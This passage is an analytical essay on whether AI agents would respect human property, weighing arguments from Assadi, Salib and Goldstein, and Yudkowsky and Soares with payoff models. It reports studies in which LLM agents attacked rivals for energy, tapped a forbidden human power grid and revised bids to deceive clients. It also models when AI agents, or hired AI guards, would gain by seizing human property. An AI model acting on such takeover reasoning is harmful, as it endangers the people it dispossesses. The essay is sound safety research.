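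In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that AI agents might respect human property. He had just attended a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they were missing something. People who had to retire abroad, he argued, would look for company they liked, low prices and safety from theft, rather than compare surveys of each country's values. Living among vastly more capable robots would be similar, because people would have few skills to offer and would depend on what they owned. Hanson thought people could prosper if the robots dealt with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

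*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares the gains from trading with the world economy to the gains if the world economy's main goal were to please you. Shared values would clearly be better, if we could get them. But in *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that enforcing contracts between generations would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AI systems, and all the systems they build, will always have benign values.

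A foreign retiree's property is safe because the country's courts recognize foreigners as owners, but Hanson's 2009 post does not explain why robots would continue to recognize people as owners.

### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post from the turn of 2026, Guive Assadi proposes that AI agents with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages and own things. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.) Assadi argues that these agents would need others to respect their property so that they could keep what they earned. They would also need other agents to go on working and investing, which few will do if they may lose the proceeds. If a group of agents seized everything people own, every agent would learn that ownership can fail and would have to consider whether its own property might be taken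 next. Assadi concludes that AI agents would have reason to leave human property alone even if taking it were easy and people did no useful work.

Unlike in the hawk-dove game, the owner doesn't have to be able to hurt anyone. The cost of taking is a K that the takers bring on themselves by making their own property less safe. Nor does Assadi assume that AI agents have an instinct to respect property, since people seem to lack one too. Hunter-gatherer groups made their best hunters share the kill, and ridiculed, shunned or finally murdered those who refused. (The example also shows that a group can live for a long time with routine taking from one kind of owner.)

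Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could win any civil war that followed. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterward, which would be an economic disaster.

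Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, questioned this comparison in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026). He argued that Alaskans would resist, and that they are similar enough to other Americans that a Texan can easily imagine being next. People living among AI agents might neither resist nor resemble the agents. Alaskans also do useful work, which people may no longer do.

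The evidence of economic disaster comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants between 1918 and 1921. According to the figures Assadi gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. The civil war at the time must account for some of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took from people whose work the economy needed. Peasants plant less when they expect to lose the grain, whereas taking land from an idle owner leaves just as much land to farm. After the Second World War, Japan made landlords sell most of their rented farmland at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, and the economy grew rapidly in the following decades. American occupation authorities supervised that reform, which may have reassured other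 owners that it would not extend to them.

How much fear would it take to restrain AI agents? Let h be the share of all property that people own. If the agents seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every agent's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Let r be the chance that an agent later loses everything because of the precedent. Leaving aside any damage to the economy, the seizure makes agents poorer on average if

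(1 − r)/(1 − h) < 1,

which means r > h. If people own half of everything, agents must expect more than a 50 per cent chance of ruin before they do better to hold back. If people own a hundredth, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. Assadi expects AI agents to end up with most property whatever people do, so the argument should become stronger over time, provided that r does not shrink as fast as h.

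In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why an AI agent that still does useful work should feel threatened when the only victims are owners who do no useful work. Assadi answered that AI keeps improving, so an agent that is useful today will eventually become obsolete and have to live on its savings, as people would. Grafen's distinction between age and adult size applies here, because AI agents can expect to become obsolete, as a young animal can expect to grow old, but they can't expect to become human.

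The very best agents might never become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they would still hold back from taking human property, because weaker agents that felt threatened might demand higher wages or stop work. Filan replied that the best agents could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, which the other 49 states could not do to Alaska. Assadi answered that the weaker agents could threaten to destroy their computers first, and that simple repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap AI systems. But an agent that carried out its threat to destroy its computers would destroy itself, so the threat has the same weakness as a weak owner's threat to fight.

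### Restraint for the sake of trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also proposes letting AI agents own property and make contracts, but its argument does not depend on precedent. In its model, people and AI agents first face a single choice between attacking and leaving each other alone. If neither attacks, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would get more if neither did.

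A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as a vaccine for computing power. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

AI agents in this model hold back from taking people's property to keep a useful partner, much as a high-ranking monkey may spare the food of a companion that grooms it. This reason would apply even to a lone AI with no other agents to alarm, but not if people were useless to it. Assadi's argument would still apply if people were useless, but it gives a lone AI no reason to hold back.

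The figure of 1,667 assumes that a distant trade counts as much as the next one. If each trade is instead worth a fraction d of the one before, all future trades together are worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that if later trades counted for less, cooperation would in general just take more trades to come out ahead, but this holds only above that threshold. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the last, the total never passes 3,000. A small chance at each step that people will stop being useful has the same effect.

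Even with enough trade, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein think people might still have something to sell to agents that are better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because using the chips to steer repair robots would take them away from more valuable work. This fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy, because it would then do better to keep the energy and let people starve. If human labour becomes worth nothing to AIs, only the argument from precedent is left,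 since Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would no longer keep people safe.

### Narrower rules about who can own

The fear that their own property will be seized next deters AI agents from seizing human property only if they cannot easily settle on a narrower rule about whose property is protected. Assadi considers three rules that could become focal points: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or only for AIs.

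Assadi accepts that the argument would fail if a single AI became dominant, because it would have no other agents to contend with. Such an AI would probably require an accelerating loop in which AI improves its own software. Assadi puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because the supply of chips would barely grow in the meantime, though the underlying estimates of past software progress are very noisy. Assadi expects AI agents to enter the economy gradually, because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and to become dependent on the existing system of property as a result. Some of the post's examples of what AI finds hard, such as online shopping, are already out of date, but the argument requires only that some gaps last long enough for this dependence to develop. Assadi told AXRP that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is perhaps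 5 to 10 per cent even if AI agents get property rights, mainly because of the single-AI scenario, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) answers the same question in an entry called *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. The entry says that whether one AI will dominate is "a hard call", but that several AIs might also merge or jointly build a successor that pursues all their goals. A single owner could then emerge without any sudden jump in ability.

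AIs that remain separate might still trust one another enough not to worry about losing their own property next. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AIs could inspect one another's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to make checking easier, or oversee the construction of a third AI to represent them both. People could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

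Assadi doubts that such methods would entirely remove coordination problems. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves. A party to a joint project could hide a back door in the new AI that a less sophisticated partner might not find. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or cannot bind their future selves.

The objection holds even if they do not disappear, because inspection only has to bring r below h. If people own a tenth of all property, AI agents gain by taking it when they are 95 per cent sure that the taking will stop there. Assadi could better reply that agents have most to fear from successors that don't exist yet and so can't be inspected. To feel safe, agents would have to control what later generations of AI are like, which is the problem people now have with AI.

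Assadi also observes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but doesn't seize his stock. The comparison would be closer if Amazon ran the courts, but Amazon operates under laws it does not control, and a court would punish it for taking the stock.

### Hens, ants and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the third rule, property for AIs and nobody else, would come naturally to AIs. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that he is a thief. An AI could likewise take from people without making other AIs think that it would steal from them. (Hume had said much the same of creatures too weak to make anyone feel their resentment.)

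Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people would end up with almost all the power, though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end.

Assadi replies that people do not trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, if we could communicate with them. People can communicate with AIs, so people would not be in the ants' position. The lack of communication explains why nobody hires ants, but it does not explain why builders ignore their nests. Assadi's argument is also supposed to hold when people have no useful work to offer, and in that case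 being able to discuss wages would not help them.

In the AXRP interview, Filan raised a harder version of the problem. People kill pigs even though pigs seem to understand not wanting to die. If people feared precedents, they would worry that AIs might one day treat them the same way. Assadi answered that animals do not follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AI agents will know that better ones are coming. But Filan and Assadi agreed that most people who work on the dangers of AI, and so have thought about it, still eat meat. This is only their impression, and one person's diet hardly sets a precedent. Still, it suggests that the fear of someday being next is a weak motive when the victim is of a different kind.

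In the mouse city example, the human residents can take everything from the mice without alarming one another, because none of them could be mistaken for a mouse. AI agents may be less sure that no one will ever class them with people, so the example does not address the disputed step, which is whether they could take human property without alarming one another.

### Where the line falls

The argument from precedent depends on whether AI agents can treat humans as a separate class of owners and all expect that distinction to last. If they can, taking from humans threatens no other owners, and r is close to zero. If they can't, each seizure makes other owners less safe.

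Societies have often denied property rights to one group without making other groups' property less secure. Before the Civil War, southern states treated enslaved people as property and denied them the right to own any, and white farmers did not conclude that their own land was at risk. Assadi discusses the Cherokee, who took up modern farming under a policy that President Jefferson favoured. President Jackson abandoned that policy, and the government drove them off their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that harmed even the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers. But settlers did not see the precedent as a threat to their own property. The Cherokee case is also evidence against the hope that integration protects weak owners. The Cherokee were removed even though they had treaties with the United States and its Supreme Court had ruled in 1832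 that Georgia's laws had no force on their land.

The line between people who are targeted and people who are spared can also move. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Most German owners were less likely to become targets than his congregation was, and many of them bought Jewish businesses cheaply.

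These cases suggest that a seizure frightens owners who were nearly included in it and hardly affects the rest. How close AI agents would be to being included depends on the reason they see for taking from people.

| Why people lose their property | AI agents that might be next |
|---|---|
| They are human | Almost none, except perhaps digital copies of human minds |
| They no longer do useful work | Any agent that newer models may replace |
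| They cannot defend themselves | All but the strongest |
| They cannot use the most advanced ways of making agreements | Agents that later advances leave behind |

AI agents that wanted to take people's property without alarming one another would say they were doing it because the owners were human. This is a clearer criterion than race or nationality, since there are few borderline cases. But other agents couldn't tell from the act alone whether that was the real reason, because the people would also be idle and defenceless. Suppose an agent sees one chance in five that the real rule is to dispossess the idle, and expects to be idle itself one day. Then r is 0.2, which is enough to restrain it if people own a tenth of all property, but not if they own a third.

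People may be able to influence where the line between the two sides falls. Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against people, since they could just as well form coalitions that include some people and exclude some AIs. But denying AIs rights would give them a common grievance, and slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that enemies limit their conflicts by relying on similarities, such as both having cities and civilians they want spared, which AIs may not have. Both sides would still own property, however, and could agree to respect it. Goldstein also notes that this reasoning does not apply when one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting, as when people step on anthills.

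If AI agents owned shares in the same companies as people, or lent money to human landowners, a seizure would be harder, though not impossible, to confine to one class of owner. During the First World War, the United States seized and sold German-owned companies and patents, including the American business of the drug maker Bayer. American investors were not frightened away, and an American company bought the Bayer business at auction. The government had removed one class of owner from an economy with mixed ownership and left the others in place. The war made the line between German and other owners unusually clear, but the line between people and AIs might be even clearer.

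### Losing property by law

AI agents that can vote or influence governments could also take property through taxes or new rules about who may hold it. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, to make war less likely. If AI voters came to outnumber people, this reform would give them a lawful way to take people's property.

Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse worry, that people might tax AIs that cannot vote so heavily that their property rights become worthless. They point out that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because it would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This incentive protects people who still have something to sell, but not those who only own things. Assadi told AXRP the story of Yelü Chucai, who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning China into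 pasture. The plan was worthwhile for the Mongols because the Chinese would go on working.

Owners may also lose most, but not all, of their property. Jefferson expected tribes that took up modern farming to need much less land, perhaps a tenth by Assadi's estimate in the AXRP interview. The government would then have pressed them to give up most of the rest in return for ploughs and training. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. AI agents could likewise reason that people need only a small part of what they own. The argument from precedent is mainly an argument against total seizure and is much weaker against a forced sale that leaves the owner comfortable.

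A tax on humans alone would require the same distinction between humans and AI agents as a seizure would. But a tax that treats every owner alike could still ruin only those without wages. Suppose someone with no wages owns land worth 100, collects 4 a year in rent and spends 2 on living. Without a tax, the owner gets richer. With a yearly tax of 5 per cent of the land's value, the owner has to sell some land each year and, if rents and prices stay the same, has none left after about 40 years. An AI agent with the same land and a good wage can pay the tax from its wages and keep the land.

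Such a tax can work without anyone deciding who counts as human, and no owner loses everything all at once. The fear of being next could still restrain AI agents, because those that expect to become obsolete would have to pay the tax themselves once they retired. They might oppose it or ask for an exemption for retired AIs, which would make the tax depend on deciding who counts as human.

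## AI agents in competition: can taking only from humans spread?

Assadi's argument is about AI agents that think ahead and worry about precedents. But competition can change how agents behave even if none of them thinks about precedents, because people and companies will run more copies of the agents that do best. Suppose every agent at first respects every owner, human or AI, and then a variant appears that still respects AI owners but takes from human ones.

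Let h be the share of the variant's encounters as a challenger in which the owner is human. The other agents give way whenever they are challengers, so they get 0. The variant gives way only to agents, so in an average encounter as a challenger it gains

h[(1 − q)V − qC − K].

As an owner, the variant that takes only from humans does exactly as well as other agents, because everyone respects agents' property. If humans have no chance of winning a fight (q = 0), the variant's advantage is h(V − K), so it spreads whenever K is less than V. The formula extends the standard hawk-dove game to two classes of owner and is not a published result.

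The share h affects how fast the variant spreads, but not whether it does. Suppose that V = 1 and K = 0.5, that each agent makes one challenge per round and earns 1 from other activities, and that agents multiply in proportion to their earnings. If one challenge in ten is to a human owner, the variant grows from one agent in a thousand to half the population in about 140 rounds. If only one challenge in a hundred is to a human owner, the same growth takes nearly 1,400 rounds.

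An animal that attacks every weak owner will eventually have descendants that attack one another. The variant that takes only from humans avoids this problem because all its copies are agents, and they respect agents' property. But a second variant might also take from obsolete agents that can no longer defend themselves, and it would spread for the same reason. Its own copies would one day become obsolete and lose their property, but this wouldn't put them at a disadvantage, because the same would happen to agents that never take anything. Agents would therefore be right to fear that they will be next, but their fear wouldn't stop the second variant from spreading.

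### A loss that everyone shares

Suppose that each seizure makes all agents' property less secure, and that together they lose L = 100 as a result. With 1,000 agents, each loses 0.1. The taker also gains V = 1, for a net gain of 0.9, while the agents as a group lose 99. If every agent makes one seizure, each gains 1 from its own seizure and loses 100 from the 1,000 seizures combined.

An agent that considered only its own interests would hold back if its share of the total loss, L, were greater than its gain, V. In this example, there would have to be fewer than 100 agents, or the agent would have to bear more than a hundredth of the loss. Even then, selection can favour taking if agents multiply according to how well they do compared with one another. With 50 agents, each seizure gives the taker 1, but every agent, including the taker, loses 2. The taker ends up 1 worse off and the others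 2 worse off, so the taker spreads.

Agents who fear the precedent therefore share an interest in preventing seizures, but each has little reason to forgo one itself. As described earlier, whether a seizure makes agents poorer depends on how the risk of ruin compares with humans' share of all property. The prospect of that loss restrains agents only if they decide together.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of group size. The study simulated 512 users, each with an AI agent that played games in groups. Three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had written the agents' strategies under instructions to favour either the group or the individual agent. After each set of games, every user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction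 if that user had earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Users favouring the group, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users favouring the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
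| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group. An agent that keeps its contribution of 1 gives up a return of 0.5 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Seizing human property is similar, since the taker keeps the whole gain and bears a share of the loss that shrinks as the population grows. But no agent in these games owns anything that another could seize, so the games don't directly test respect for owners.

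### Punishing the taker

A penalty that falls only on the taker does not shrink as the population grows. As with the neighbour who might seize an infant's house, the penalty has to be larger if the others are less likely to catch the taker. But they can confiscate at most what the taker owns, W, so even the largest possible fine deters it only if they catch it with probability above V/(V + W). An agent with little property is therefore hard to deter.

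An AI agent may also run as thousands of copies. Shutting down the copy that took something hardly affects the rest, which may share the gains. An effective penalty has to fall on all the copies or on the company that runs them.

It is unclear who would pay to catch and punish takers. Suppose that punishing one costs 5 and that each seizure this prevents saves the agents 100 between them. A single agent among 1,000 saves only 0.1 per seizure, so it would have to prevent more than 50 to come out ahead. An agent that bore a tenth of the total loss would save 10 from the first seizure it prevented and might pay for enforcement by itself, as a large state may enforce borders because it benefits from a stable order. Without such an agent, all 1,000 could contribute 0.005 each, but an agent that refused to pay would get the same protection, so somebody would have to punish those who refused.

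*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* mentions the political scientist Robert Axelrod's version of this problem, in which a norm needs a second norm to enforce it, the second needs a third, and so on. The bourgeois strategy avoids this regress because owners defend themselves, but a rule that protects owners who cannot defend themselves still needs the chain of enforcing norms.

Willingness to punish can also fade without anyone noticing. Suppose the expected penalty is 3 if every agent is willing to punish takers, and falls in proportion as fewer are. With V = 1, taking is unprofitable as long as more than a third are willing. But while nobody takes, agents that would never punish do as well as those that would, so the willing share can drift below a third by chance, just as an animal's readiness to fight can drift when it goes unused. Once takers appear, agents that punish them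 do worse than agents that don't, so selection reduces the punishers' share further. This would change if punishers could keep what they confiscated, as in the Fijian villages where people steal from those with bad reputations. But that would require other agents to consider it wrong to rob a human.

Defence is easier to organise when the defenders benefit from it. In Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017), enough doves together can drive hawks away and then share the resource they protected. AI agents that defended human property would get no share of it unless humans paid them.

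### Hiring guards

Humans who still own property could hire AI agents strong enough to deter challengers. Such an agent might prefer to run when an attack came, as a weak owner would, but its builders could design it to fight anyway, a commitment that an animal cannot make.

The guard could also take the property for itself. Suppose it earns a wage w each year and has a yearly chance d of losing the job for unrelated reasons, such as a newer model replacing it. Leaving aside interest, it can expect to earn w/d in total if it stays loyal, whereas taking the property would bring V once and end the job. With nothing else to restrain it, the guard stays loyal only if w is greater than dV. If the land is worth 100 and d is 5 per cent, the wage has to exceed 5 a year. The landowner in the earlier tax example, who collected 4 a year in rent, could not afford that. If d were 1 per cent, a wage slightly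 above 1 would be enough.

Hiring several guards to watch one another does not reduce the total wage bill if they can conspire. Ten guards who stole the property and shared it would each get a tenth, so each would need a tenth of the single guard's wage to stay loyal. The owner saves money only if the guards cannot trust one another enough to conspire, for example because rival companies built them.

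A simulation by Dai, Zhang and colleagues, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), illustrates the benefit and the danger of a strong protector. Nine agents running a 2023 language model, GPT-3.5, each started with some land and food, and could farm, trade or rob one another. A victim could resist or submit. If it submitted, the robber became its permanent superior and was supposed to protect it from others. In 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 per cent of all actions to 4 per cent once every agent had submitted to a single ruler. But subordinates could not refuse when their own superior robbed them. The researchers had written the rules of submission into the simulation, so the agents did not invent this kind of protection.

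Robbers in the simulation also struck again sooner when a victim had given in than when it had resisted, as we would expect if agents learn that some owners are safe to rob. However, the agents differed too little in strength to show what happens to a very weak owner. With the standard settings, the weaker agent would win at least 36 per cent of fights in about 95 per cent of pairs.

### What training and markets select for

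Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but developers choose what training rewards, so an agent that takes from humans gains an advantage only if the property it takes improves its score. Developers can also test agents with staged opportunities to steal, and reject any that do. An agent that steals at one opportunity in a hundred would have a more than 99 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 500 tests, provided it behaves in the tests as it would in real use. But a developer that screens its agents may lose business to one that does not, so competition between companies could still favour agents that steal.

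Customers have a reason to choose agents that are honest with *them*, but may benefit when their agents take from others. Suppose an agent has business worth 10 and can gain 1 by robbing a third party. It loses on the robbery only if more than a tenth of its business leaves as a result. Human customers might well leave over the robbery, but they would have less influence if agents did most of the buying.

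Customers may also fail to recognise dishonesty directed at them. In an experiment by Ying, Dai and colleagues, *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Another language model played the client, which saw the agents' claims but not their true abilities. After each session, agents could revise their strategies. In the version that explicitly allowed deception, agents running the model Qwen won 12 per cent of contracts before revising their strategies and 56 per cent afterwards, and their revised bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but one round of revision cannot show that no honest strategy could displace it. The client also had no chance to discover the truth later and warn others, as real customers often do.

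Copying can spread a behaviour much faster than natural selection because users can switch agents without waiting for births and deaths. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users know which model and instruction a successful rival uses, but not what the rival's agent does. A user could therefore adopt an agent without realising that it earns so much by taking from humans.

Selection does not always favour selfish agents. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated hunter-gatherers that could hunt together, share food, fight and rob, succeeding more often against weaker victims. Each had one of four moral outlooks and passed it to its offspring. Across 20 runs, selfish agents did badly, while those that cared about everyone, or about anyone who cared in return, survived most reliably, mainly because they cooperated. A hunter that robs other hunters loses partners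 it needs, but an AI agent that robs only humans may lose nothing if humans have no useful work to offer.

If all agents belonged to one tightly coordinated group, no variant could gain by breaking the rules, so selection between agents would stop. A group that had decided to respect human property could keep doing so without being overtaken by less scrupulous rivals. But the argument from precedent would then fail, as Assadi accepts, so whether humans kept their property would depend on what the group wanted and on any K from outside it.

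### Experiments in which agents can fight or take

None of the following experiments gives an agent property and varies only its ability to defend it. Some use the hawk-dove game, usually under another name. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that it is mathematically equivalent to the games economists call Chicken and Snowdrift. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes Chicken among five games for comparing language models. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities played Snowdrift and chose the peaceful option 53 per cent of the time. The players in these games have no roles, so they cannot follow a rule about ownership.

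*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) shows how badly agents can do without such a rule. Pairs of identical small language models played ten rounds of Snowdrift. An agent got 5 if it alone fought, 3 if both yielded, 1 if it alone yielded and 0 if both fought. In 583 of 600 pairs running Qwen 2.5, both agents changed their action every round. Most of these pairs yielded together and then fought together, averaging 1.5 per round, half of what they would have earned by taking turns. The agents could have used a label such as "owner" to decide who should yield, but the experiment did not include one. Letting them exchange a sentence before each round made their behaviour much steadier.

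Other experiments let a powerful agent take what weaker ones have left. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), three simulated agents each took a limited amount from a shared pool of money, and a fourth, the "king", could then take as much of the remainder as it liked. The rest doubled before the next round, up to a maximum. Among six models that Borah reports in detail, the king's average take ranged from 30 per cent of the remainder for GPT-4o to 96 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In two runs that lasted all 12 rounds, one with GPT-4o and one with OpenAI's o3, the king took little at first and a large share only at the end. That looks more like preserving a source of income than respecting the others' claims, because the king had no reason to leave anything once the pool would not grow again.

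Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with little energy and no source of more, so they had almost nothing to lose. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model. Adding a sentence that described the situation as a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks to 17 per cent, so its behaviour depended on more than the payoffs. Neither agent could block an attack, but either could strike first, so they were equally strong.

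*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the case of human property. Four agents needed power to survive for 13 turns. They could share a battery or tap a grid that supplied human hospitals and homes. Their instructions described tapping the grid as forbidden and a major ethical violation. The humans could not resist, and the simulation imposed no penalty, so q was zero and any K had to come from the agents' training and instructions. Some of the 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. Groups running Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per run when power was scarce and about 20 times when they had enough to survive without it.

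Mohammadi and Yavari then added a message after each tap telling the agent that it felt guilty, and rewarded cooperation with a message of satisfaction. When power was scarce, this reduced Qwen's taps to about 7 per run. Giving similar moral instructions in advance reduced them only to about 21, partly because some agents planned to take the power first and make amends later. A builder could easily add such a K because the messages required no retraining, but a competitor could just as easily omit it.
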